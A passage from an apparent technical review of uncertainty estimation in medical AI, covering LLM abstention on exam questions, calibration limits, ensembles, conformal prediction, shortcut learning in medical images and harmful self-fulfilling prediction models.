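A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 exam questions with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option for 19% of the questions and GPT-4o for 38%. GPT-5 did worse by this measure, but it gave a wrong answer with high stated confidence on only 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. With the original options, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 83%.

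The test is somewhat unfair, because removing an option doesn't remove information about the patient. A good doctor might still work out the diagnosis and want to answer "none of these". MetaMedQA has separate options for "none of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose "none of the above" for 74% of the questions where that was the correct answer, but "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6%.

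Prompts can greatly change this behaviour. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho didn't tell GPT-6 Sol that some questions might be unanswerable, but they cite earlier work in which GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of such questions with an ordinary prompt and for 44% to 52% with prompts that gave this warning. Vaguer warnings may not be enough, since Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that adding notes about incomplete or ambiguous clinical details barely changed the confidence of the models they tested.

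Exam questions supply all the facts, whereas a doctor has to find them in the patient's record. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems that search real hospital records, some built on leading models and others on models with public weights. For each of 750 cases, the system had to answer a question such as whether staff had followed a protocol. It could answer yes or no, or report that the data were missing or that the case was medically ambiguous. The last two answers roughly correspond to needing more information and needing an expert's judgement.

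The best system chose the correct answer from four options in 76% of cases. All 16 systems were more likely to give a definite answer when they should have deferred than to defer when a definite answer was possible. A group of AI models produced the reference answers by applying rules that clinicians had approved. Clinicians checked only a sample of these answers, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference.

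## Why is there no settled theory to check these estimates against?

Pharmacologists can use the equation for a drug infusion to calculate how an error in the clearance changes the predicted concentration, even for an untreated patient. A deep network instead gets its weights from data, so developers can check its uncertainty estimates only against more data. In an interview with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Begoli warned that uncertainty quantification is difficult to build on so many unknown and data-sensitive components.

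Gillis and Trappenberg describe a 2018 result for infinitely wide networks, which behave like a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty mathematicians understand well. But hospitals use finite networks, and the theory for those has several gaps.

### Nobody observes a patient's true risk

Suppose a model estimates that a man has a 30% risk of a heart attack in the next ten years. If he has one, his true risk could have been 5% or 95%, because the outcome rules out only a risk of zero. Nobody can rerun the ten years to see how often he would have a heart attack.

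A hospital can test the prediction only on a group. Of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 300 should have a heart attack, give or take roughly 14. Even a perfect result would leave each patient's true risk unknown, because two large populations with identical medical records can have different individual risks. In the first, everyone might have a true risk of 30%. In the second, 30% of people might carry an unmeasured gene variant that makes a heart attack certain, while the rest can't have one. A random sample of 1,000 people from either population would contain about 300 heart attacks, with the same chance variation, so the hospital couldn't tell from these records which population it had sampled. The 30% prediction is well calibrated in both populations, although it is wrong for everyone in the second.

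An uncertainty estimate adds a claim about the prediction, for example that a predicted probability of 30% could be off by 5 points. Researchers can check this claim directly only if they set the true probability themselves. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) did this in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, using 13 partly synthetic datasets for which they could calculate the correct uncertainty. Two designs related to Gaussian processes came closest to the correct values. Most methods missed the part of the uncertainty that came from the network's own bias.

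Suppose that the training data leave a range of plausible values for a patient's true blood pressure, centred on 140 mmHg with a standard deviation of 6, but the network predicts 150. The expected squared error is 6² + 10² = 136. A method that measures only the spread of plausible values would give 36, because it ignores the prediction's bias of 10 mmHg. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argue that neglecting bias is a general fault of methods that try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

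### Why training can't teach a network how unsure to be

The standard account, Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), contrasts a forecaster who is sure that the chance of rain is 50% with one who estimates 20% but is unsure of that figure because data are scarce. An evidential network is supposed to learn this difference from training cases that each have one known diagnosis.

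Take a patient for whom the network could produce either of two outputs. Output A gives a 50% risk with complete certainty. Output B gives equal weight to a risk of 20% and a risk of 80%, which also averages 50%. There are two obvious ways to score them when the diagnosis turns out to be positive:

- If the loss is the negative logarithm of the average risk, both outputs score 0.693. Training has no reason to prefer either.
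- If the loss is the average of the negative logarithms, A scores 0.693 and B scores (1.609 + 0.223)/2 = 0.916. Training then favours A, even if the network has seen only a handful of similar patients.

A negative diagnosis gives the same scores. No loss function can solve the problem, because the chance of a positive diagnosis is 50% whether the right description of the evidence is A or B. Any given output therefore has the same expected loss in both situations, so the output with the lowest expected loss can't be A in one and B in the other.

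*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss does not push a network to represent this second level of uncertainty faithfully. The scale of an evidential network's uncertainty therefore depends heavily on the penalty that developers add. The resulting scores may still rank patients usefully.

A and B could be told apart if each patient could have two independent outcomes under identical conditions. Both outcomes would be positive in 25% of such patients if A were right, and in (0.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 34% if B were right. Several radiologists can read the same scan, which gives repeated labels of a sort, but each patient's outcome can be observed only once.

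### Priors without clinical meaning

The spread in Bayesian averaging comes from Bayes' rule rather than a special loss function, but the method requires a prior, a statement of which weights are plausible before training. A pharmacologist can defend the claim that a patient's drug clearance lies between 4 and 6 litres an hour, but nobody can defend such a range for one of a network's million weights. Developers usually choose a bell curve centred on zero for convenience.

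Such a prior can imply very different risks for the same patient depending on the unit of measurement. In the simplest possible network, logit(p) = wx, where p is the patient's risk, x is a blood test result, and the prior for w is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. For a patient with x = 1, the prior gives about a two-thirds chance that the risk lies between 27% and 73%. If the laboratory switches to a unit ten times smaller, the same patient has x = 10, and the prior gives an 83% chance that the risk is below 10% or above 90%.

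With enough data, the prior hardly matters for ordinary patients, but it still matters a great deal for unusual ones. If some weights affect only the predictions for patients with mirrored organs, and no such patient is in the training data, those weights keep their prior distribution after training. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty for these patients, for whom a hospital most needs it, then comes from a prior the developers chose for convenience. Gillis and Trappenberg say the choice of prior remains under-examined.

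Approximation is a second problem. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues used a very slow but more exact method to compute reference posteriors for neural networks (a posterior is the distribution of the weights after training). According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this work confirmed that approximations that need little compute often differ substantially from these reference posteriors.

In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) compared a fast estimate of epistemic uncertainty with a slow reference method on small artificial two-class problems. Agreement between the two varied with the shape of the boundary between the classes. The rank correlation was 0.99 when a straight line separated the classes, 0.68 when each class lay in opposite corners of a square, and 0.44 when the classes formed rings. Agreement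 generally improved with larger networks. But a hospital doesn't know the shape of the true boundary between sick and healthy patients, and for a large medical network it has no reference posterior to check the estimate against.

### What sets the size of an ensemble's disagreement?

Ensembles outperform these approximations in most benchmarks, but Young proves that the disagreement among an ensemble's networks can depend on the training procedure rather than on the uncertainty that remains given the data.

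For example, suppose each network in an ensemble computes a risk score as one weight times the patient's age plus a second weight for a rare gene, and no training patient has the gene. The gene's value is then always zero in training, so the second weight never changes from its random starting value. For a new patient who has the gene, the networks' scores vary with the same standard deviation as those starting values. If the developers double the starting values, this spread doubles, although the data are the same. If they add weight decay and train for long enough, the second weight shrinks towards zero in every network, and so does the spread.

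Young derives the general formula for training that fits every case exactly. The ensemble's variance is

α² × ‖Px‖²,

where α is the scale of the starting weights and Px is the part of the new patient's inputs on which the training data give no information. The true epistemic uncertainty doesn't appear in it. In Young's experiments, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

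The second result concerns networks trained on many datasets so that they can make predictions for a new one without retraining. When these networks form an ensemble, they all converge on the same answer, even if that answer is uncertain. In Young's test, their disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed constant.

The formula also helps explain why ensembles work in practice. Px is larger for patients unlike those in the training data, so the networks disagree more about them, and a hospital can use that disagreement to rank patients by uncertainty. But it can't treat the disagreement as a measured amount, such as "this risk is uncertain by 12 points", without checking it some other way.

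### Does mutual information measure the right thing?

Even a perfect posterior has to be summarised in a number, usually mutual information, the disagreement term in the entropy decomposition. In 2023 Wimmer and colleagues listed properties that uncertainty measures should have and showed that the entropy-based ones lack several. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) work through three of these properties and defend mutual information.

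Researchers disagree about whether complete ignorance should produce the highest epistemic uncertainty. Measured by mutual information, this uncertainty is about 0.28 bits if every risk from 0% to 100% is equally plausible for a patient, and 1 bit if only 0% and 100% are plausible, and equally so. Wimmer's group would expect the first case to have the higher value, because in the second the doctor has already excluded nearly every possibility. Alamri and colleagues reply that mutual information measures how far the plausible predictions lie from their average, and 0% and 100% are as far from it as they can be. For a decision about surgery, their view seems more useful, since one of those two predictions must be completely wrong about the patient.

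Another proposed requirement is that uncertainty should stay the same when a range of plausible risks moves up or down without changing width. Mutual information doesn't meet this requirement, since it is about 0.043 bits when the risks are spread evenly between 45% and 85%, and 0.039 bits between 30% and 70%. The effect is stronger near zero, where two networks that predict 1% and 5% have about nine times as much mutual information as two that predict 48% and 52%. This happens because the logarithmic loss weighs differences near 0% and 100% more heavily. Many doctors would agree that a fivefold difference in a small risk is the more serious disagreement, so it isn't obvious that a good measure should meet the requirement.

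The third property is that a wider spread around the same average should increase uncertainty. Total entropy doesn't increase in that case, because it depends only on the average. Mutual information does increase, although Grünefeld and colleagues describe the failure to increase as a fault of mutual information.

They prefer the variance of the predicted risks, which Sale and colleagues proposed. Variance passes the second test because shifting the range doesn't change it. It still fails the first test as Wimmer's group stated it, because variance is lower for complete ignorance (0.083) than for a choice between 0% and 100% (0.25). Alamri and colleagues conclude that each measure follows from a choice of loss, that is, from a decision about which errors are serious, and a hospital can't settle that decision with data.

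### Why coverage can't hold for every patient

Conformal prediction does not use priors, posteriors or mutual information. Its guarantee holds for any network, but only on average across cases.

In the example of a disease with a common and a rare form, coverage was 95% for the 900 patients with the common form and 45% for the 100 with the rare form. Average coverage was still the guaranteed 90%, but 55 of the 100 misses were among patients with the rare form.

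A 90% guarantee for each patient would solve this, but Foygel Barber and colleagues explained in 2021 why no procedure can offer a useful one without assumptions about the data. With measurements as detailed as a scan, no earlier patient matches the new one exactly. The calibration data would almost certainly look the same whether people exactly like this patient had a blood pressure of 120, 220 or any other value. An interval that has to be right in all of these cases must usually include every value, so its average width is infinite. For a diagnosis, the procedure would have to include every disease, however unlikely, at least 90% of the time.

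They also considered a weaker guarantee, 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Among 1,000 patients, a group of 100 may then have at most 10 misses. The difficult group isn't known in advance, and all the misses might fall in it, so the procedure must limit misses to 10 among all 1,000 patients. That requires 99% coverage overall, which usually means much larger sets. Foygel Barber's team proved that, without assumptions, no procedure can do substantially better than this crude solution.

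Hospitals can do better for groups they choose beforehand. If staff can identify the rare group before the model makes its prediction, they can calibrate it separately, provided it has enough patients. A calibration set of 99 from the mix above would include about ten from the rare group. For ten patients, the rule gives position 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, so the cut-off is the worst score in the group. For eight patients, the rule gives position 9, but there are only eight scores, so the prediction set has to list every diagnosis. Nor can anyone calibrate every possible group, since twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million combinations.

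A theory of the disease could supply the missing assumption. If we knew, for example, that risk changes only gradually with blood pressure, the outcomes of patients at 138 and 142 mmHg would be evidence about the risk of a patient at 140. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends on which patients the network has learned to treat as similar.

### Are there really two kinds of uncertainty?

The dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is partly about definitions. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof et al., 2025), a post on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference, shows that common definitions contradict each other. Its example is a case in which only the risks 0% and 100% remain plausible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it is defined as the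 number of plausible models left. If it is defined as distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar cases the network has seen.

Young found a contradiction between the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty and the standard measure of it. Young's example uses coin flips, but it also applies to a hospital that has trained a network only on adults. Suppose that a drug works in children only if some unknown biological fact is true, that the chance of this is 50%, and that the fact makes no difference in adults. The mutual information between this fact and a child's response is 1 bit. It stays at 1 bit whether the hospital has data on a hundred adults or a million, though observing one treated child would reduce it to zero. All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the standard measure, but none of it is by the standard definition, which covers only uncertainty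 that more data of the same kind would remove.

Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more of the same data would reduce and the part that only data from elsewhere would reduce. In practice, the boundary is gradual. If one in 10,000 of a hospital's patients is a child, the hospital needs data on roughly 10,000 patients before it learns much about children.

Apparent noise in the data can also come from a fault in the model. Alamri and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on 20,000 artificial cases in which a curved boundary separated the two classes. Networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. More data would not have reduced this excess, so it looked aleatoric, but it disappeared in wider networks. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about science in general and adds that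 better theory can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

The strongest practical evidence against splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts comes from experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, which Kirchhof and colleagues summarise. Across twelve methods, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates detected out-of-distribution cases about as well as the epistemic ones, and the epistemic estimates predicted disagreement between human annotators about as well as the aleatoric ones. If two scores put patients in nearly the same order, a hospital can't use one to decide who needs another test and the other to decide where to collect more data. Kirchhof's group recommends starting from the task, such as deferral, and choosing the score that works best for it. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford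 Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) also think two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers care about.

Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defend the distinction in a 2026 paper, calling it "meaningful and indispensable" for machine learning in the title. According to Alamri and colleagues, the four argue that the alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what the developers can change, such as the number of patients, the measurements or the type of model, and the distinction is clear once they specify this. In the children's drug example, a hospital can reduce the uncertainty if it can recruit children as well as adults, but not if it can recruit only adults.

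The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because the critics also say that reducibility depends on the setting. The defence justifies keeping the concepts, but it doesn't show that a particular score from a particular network measures either of them, which a hospital would need to know.

### Evidence that the estimates can be separated

Several experiments from 2026 are more encouraging than those of Mucsányi's group. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods on networks that outline lung nodules in CT, throat tumours in MRI, and parts of the optic nerve in retinal photographs. Four or five specialists had outlined each image. In theory, the aleatoric estimate should match the specialists' disagreement better than the epistemic estimate does,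 and the epistemic estimate should be better at detecting images that had been artificially degraded or came from a different camera.

For most models and tasks, the estimate expected to perform better did. Ensembles performed best overall. For the other methods, success at detecting unusual images still depended partly on the choice of aleatoric method, which suggests that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates remained mixed. The epistemic estimate was sometimes so small that total uncertainty was almost entirely aleatoric.

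Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, used separate parts of a network to estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic estimate comes from disagreement between several small prediction modules, and the aleatoric estimate comes from another module that learns to predict how much human annotators disagree. On restaurant reviews, one version's aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.74 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble, though its accuracy was about three points lower. On a dataset of emotions, the correlation was only 0.18. The comparison also favours the new method because it was trained on the same annotator disagreement that it had to predict.

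The separation between aleatoric and epistemic scores can be small. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of faces, the aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.66 with human disagreement about the emotion shown. The epistemic score, which is supposed to measure something else, did nearly as well at 0.59, though the difference is statistically clear.

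These studies relied on several human labels per case, either to train the aleatoric estimate or to test it. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) applies the idea to medicine by training a model on the combined opinions of several experts, so that nobody has to consult them all about each new patient. The approach is sensible for the outline of a tumour, which several radiologists can draw. It can't work in the same way for a ten-year risk of a heart attack, because each patient has only one outcome.

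### Can guarantees and tests replace a theory?

One could argue that a theory of uncertainty estimates would be intellectually satisfying but isn't necessary. Doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood, because trials showed that they worked. Similarly, conformal prediction guarantees coverage without any theory of the network, and a hospital can measure calibration on its own patients.

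The argument works well for common conditions in a stable population. If a hospital's prediction sets have contained the right diagnosis for 90% of several thousand recent patients, and nothing about the patients or equipment has changed, they will probably contain it for about 90% of the next thousand. The hospital can rely on that rate without knowing what the network's weights mean.

The coverage guarantee is weaker for a single patient. In *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, Trivedi and Nord (2025) stress that such a guarantee applies to the method, not to any particular outcome. They warn against calculating uncertainty for one thing and using it to support a claim about another. A doctor who tells a patient "there is a 90% chance that your diagnosis is on this list" makes that mistake, unless separate evidence shows that the coverage holds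 for patients like this one.

Researchers usually test estimates of epistemic uncertainty by whether they detect out-of-distribution cases or pick useful new cases to label. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the scores commonly used as epistemic uncertainty are not the optimal strategies for these tasks. A correct estimate could therefore perform worse than an incorrect one. The detection test is still informative for a hospital whose goal is to detect unusual scans.

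Sample size is the hardest limit to overcome. To measure a coverage of about 90% to within 3 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 380 patients with known diagnoses. To measure it as precisely for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, the hospital has to follow about 3,800 people, and for a condition that affects one in 1,000, about 380,000. Drug trials face the same difficulty with rare side effects, so doctors rely on what they know about how the drug acts in the body. For a patient with a rare condition, a hospital would need comparable knowledge of the disease to judge whether the network's uncertainty estimate is plausible.

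## What uncertainty is missed when a model does not represent causes?

A network trained on hospital records learns what happened to patients under the care they received. Doctors often use its predictions to decide whether to change that care, but neither a prediction nor its uncertainty interval shows what would happen if they did.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Suppose a model gives a patient with pneumonia a 5% risk of death. In symbols, this is

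P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the probability of death (Y = 1) among patients with the same measurements, x, who receive the hospital's usual care. A doctor deciding whether to send the patient to intensive care needs two other probabilities,

P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) and P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x),

where Y₁ is the outcome if the patient gets intensive care and Y₀ is the outcome if the patient doesn't. Statisticians call Y₁ and Y₀ potential outcomes. The difference between their probabilities is the treatment effect.

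If the hospital gave intensive care to a share s of these patients and chose them at random, then

P(Y = 1 | x) = s × P(Y₁ = 1 | x) + (1 − s) × P(Y₀ = 1 | x).

Suppose a group of patients has a 5% risk with intensive care and a 20% risk without it. A model learns a risk of 6.5% at a hospital that gives intensive care to 90% of these patients, and 12.5% at one that gives it to half of them. Each prediction is correct for its own hospital, but the treatment effect can't be determined from either one.

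*Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) explains that a treatment's effect is hard to learn because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so one of the two potential outcomes is always missing from the data. The paper also warns against estimating an effect by changing one input and reading off the new prediction. For example, if a model predicts diabetes from body mass index and smoking, switching a patient from "smoker" to "non-smoker" gives the wrong answer, because stopping smoking would also change the patient's weight.

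### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

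The pattern was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they had a lower death rate than other patients. Patients with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble early and reach hospital sooner, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home.

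Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still rejected them. It could have corrected what the networks had learned about asthma, but it had no way of knowing what similar patterns they had learned about other groups, such as pregnant women.

An invented example shows why an uncertainty estimate would not have helped. Suppose that pneumonia patients with asthma have a 20% risk of death without intensive care and 5% with it, and that all of them receive it. The model learns 5%. With n patients, the 95% interval is about

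5% ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / n).

| Asthma patients in the data | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% to 9.3% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.96% to 5.04% |

None of these intervals contains 20%, and more data only narrows them around the wrong quantity. If the hospital provides home treatment to everyone whose predicted risk is below 10%, 2,000 of the next 10,000 asthma patients will die instead of 500.

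The interval is correct for the risk under current care. But the records would look the same whether the risk without intensive care were 6% or 60%, because no patient in them went without it. From these data alone, the only justified range for that risk is 0% to 100%. Only data from elsewhere, such as records from a hospital that treats some asthma patients on ordinary wards, can reduce this epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles and Bayesian networks can't measure it because they learn from the same records. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only while new patients receive the same care as the calibration patients.

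Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 9,847 patients from the project. The model adds up one risk score per feature, plus a few for pairs of features, and the team plotted each score with error bars from 100 resamples of the data. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the team suspects the same explanation. Doctors who know that asthma is dangerous could see the problem from the plotted scores, but the error bars didn't reveal it.

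A developer can then set the asthma score to zero or make it positive, but the data don't show how large the score should be, so the developer has to get that value from another source.

### Shortcuts in medical images

A similar problem affects images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in more demanding conditions, such as real use. Medical images offer many shortcuts because they show traces of what staff have done to the patient.

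One example is the ink that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a network trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) with and without ink, and also cropped the images to remove the ink.

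| Images of the same lesions | Melanomas found, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Adding ink more than tripled the false alarms. The lesions were the same, so the ink almost certainly caused the change. The researchers suspect that melanomas in the training images had ink around them more often than moles did. AUROC fell only slightly because the ink raised the scores of most lesions together, which harmed the decisions more than the ranking. Cropped images gave better results than images without ink. Cropping may have helped by removing other misleading details in the surrounding skin, or by making the lesion fill more of the image.

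A model that reads chest X-rays can use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 images from three US hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the combined result came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached 0.861.

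The network's AUROC in Indiana was 0.815, an imprecise estimate because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. However, a further experiment supports the explanation. The team built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the other two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

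Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. A metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own. Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used different manufacturers' scanners, and their pneumonia rates were 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department.

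Calibration doesn't expose this kind of shortcut. A model that gave every Mount Sinai patient a 34.2% risk and every NIH patient a 1.2% risk would be perfectly calibrated on those patients, even though its predictions wouldn't depend on the condition of anyone's lungs.

Some X-rays show the treatment as well as the disease. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is often easier to see than the collapse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images from patients without drains, who still need the diagnosis.

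Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and text, by adding small classifiers to its image network. The gap was much smaller (0.840 with drains and 0.812 without), but the classifiers were overconfident for both groups. The drain labels are also unreliable, so the true gap could be different. In three of five images that Pedersen and colleagues examined by eye, a patient labelled as having no drain had one.

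### Why networks agree on a shortcut

An ensemble can reveal differences between equally accurate networks, but it misses any error that comes from a rule they all share. Suppose developers train five networks on X-rays in which nearly every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain. All five learn to predict a collapsed lung from the drain, because it is easy to detect and using it lowers the loss quickly. For an emergency patient with a collapsed lung and no drain, the networks give risks of 3%, 4%, 4%, 4% and 5%. The average of 4% is far too low, but the standard deviation of only 0.6 points makes it look reliable.

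Ensembles don't always fail in this way. *Shifts* (2021), which introduced a dataset for testing models under changed conditions, argues that each network learns different misleading associations, which partly cancel when the predictions are averaged. This is more plausible when several cues are about equally easy to learn than when one dominates. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) reports that ensembles relied only on the easiest cue, such as colour, when it matched the correct answer in every training image. Rewarding disagreement during training moved some networks to other cues.

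In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) studied how shortcuts affect disagreement between the networks in an ensemble. They trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9). In some training sets, the colour of the whole image or of a single pixel gave away the group. They then showed the networks uncoloured zeros, which belong to none of the groups.

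When the colour of the whole image was a strong enough shortcut, the networks were each nearly certain of their answers but disagreed almost completely, which would give a hospital a clear warning. But when a single coloured pixel revealed the answer in every training image, the networks began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that networks may all learn the same shortcut and therefore not disagree.

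The chest drain is probably a harder case than the coloured digits because an X-ray without a drain looks like thousands of X-rays of healthy patients in the training data, for which the networks have all learned the same answer. An uncoloured zero is unlike most of the training images, so training gives each network little basis for classifying it.

Low disagreement within an ensemble may hide a shortcut that all its networks share. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports an average epistemic uncertainty of 0.024 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.307 for an ensemble trained on the NIH chest X-rays, where Oakden-Rayner's group found the drain shortcut. The paper attributes the remaining uncertainty mainly to irreducible noise in the data, but an ensemble whose networks all relied on drains could produce the same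 low disagreement. The shared errors in Lockfisch's chest X-ray experiment are another reason for caution. Other scores may not help either, since Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) found in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* that none of the confidence scores they tested on four biomedical tasks reliably prevented unnoticed errors.

A more direct check is to change the suspected shortcut and see whether the prediction changes, as the researchers did with ink. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (Le, Tran and Le, 2026) automates a version of this for a network that outlines brain tumours. The method replaces the averages and spreads of the network's internal signals, which partly reflect the scanner, with those from four training scans. If the outline changes a lot, it probably depends on how the scan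 was made.

Le and colleagues measured how well different scores identified the worst fifth of the outlines. The average AUROC was 0.836 for entropy, 0.872 for disagreement between three networks, and 0.873 for the new score, which needs only one network. Combining the new score with entropy gave 0.891, a modest improvement over using three networks, but they chose the combination on the same data they used to test it. The replaced signals also contain information about the tumour, so a large change in the outline doesn't prove that the network relied on the scanner.

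### Accurate predictions that cause harm

Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem, mainly through the example of a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The centre wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it builds a model of six-month survival and stops treating patients with a poor prognosis. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy helps.

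The numbers here are invented, with 100 patients in each group:

| | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC improves because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model was working well.

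A calibration check would reveal a change at first, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% survive. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model predicts 30%, which is correct for patients who don't get radiotherapy, and with enough patients the interval around that prediction will be narrow. The new prediction also seems to confirm that treating these patients would have been futile.

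Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it didn't change who got treatment or the change made no difference to outcomes. Stable calibration is therefore a poor sign in a model meant to improve treatment. The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one.

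In the same setting, the effect of a change in AUROC depends on who got treatment before and who gets it now:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
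| Patients with a good prognosis | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the last row. The first row covers a common use, in which doctors give a preventive drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack. Suppose two equally sized groups have risks of 30% and 10%, and the drug halves the higher risk to 15%. AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the drug worked, so a hospital would be wrong to withdraw the model for poor performance.

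According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the best safeguard is a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces the model is weaker evidence, because other things may also have changed.

### What causal methods offer

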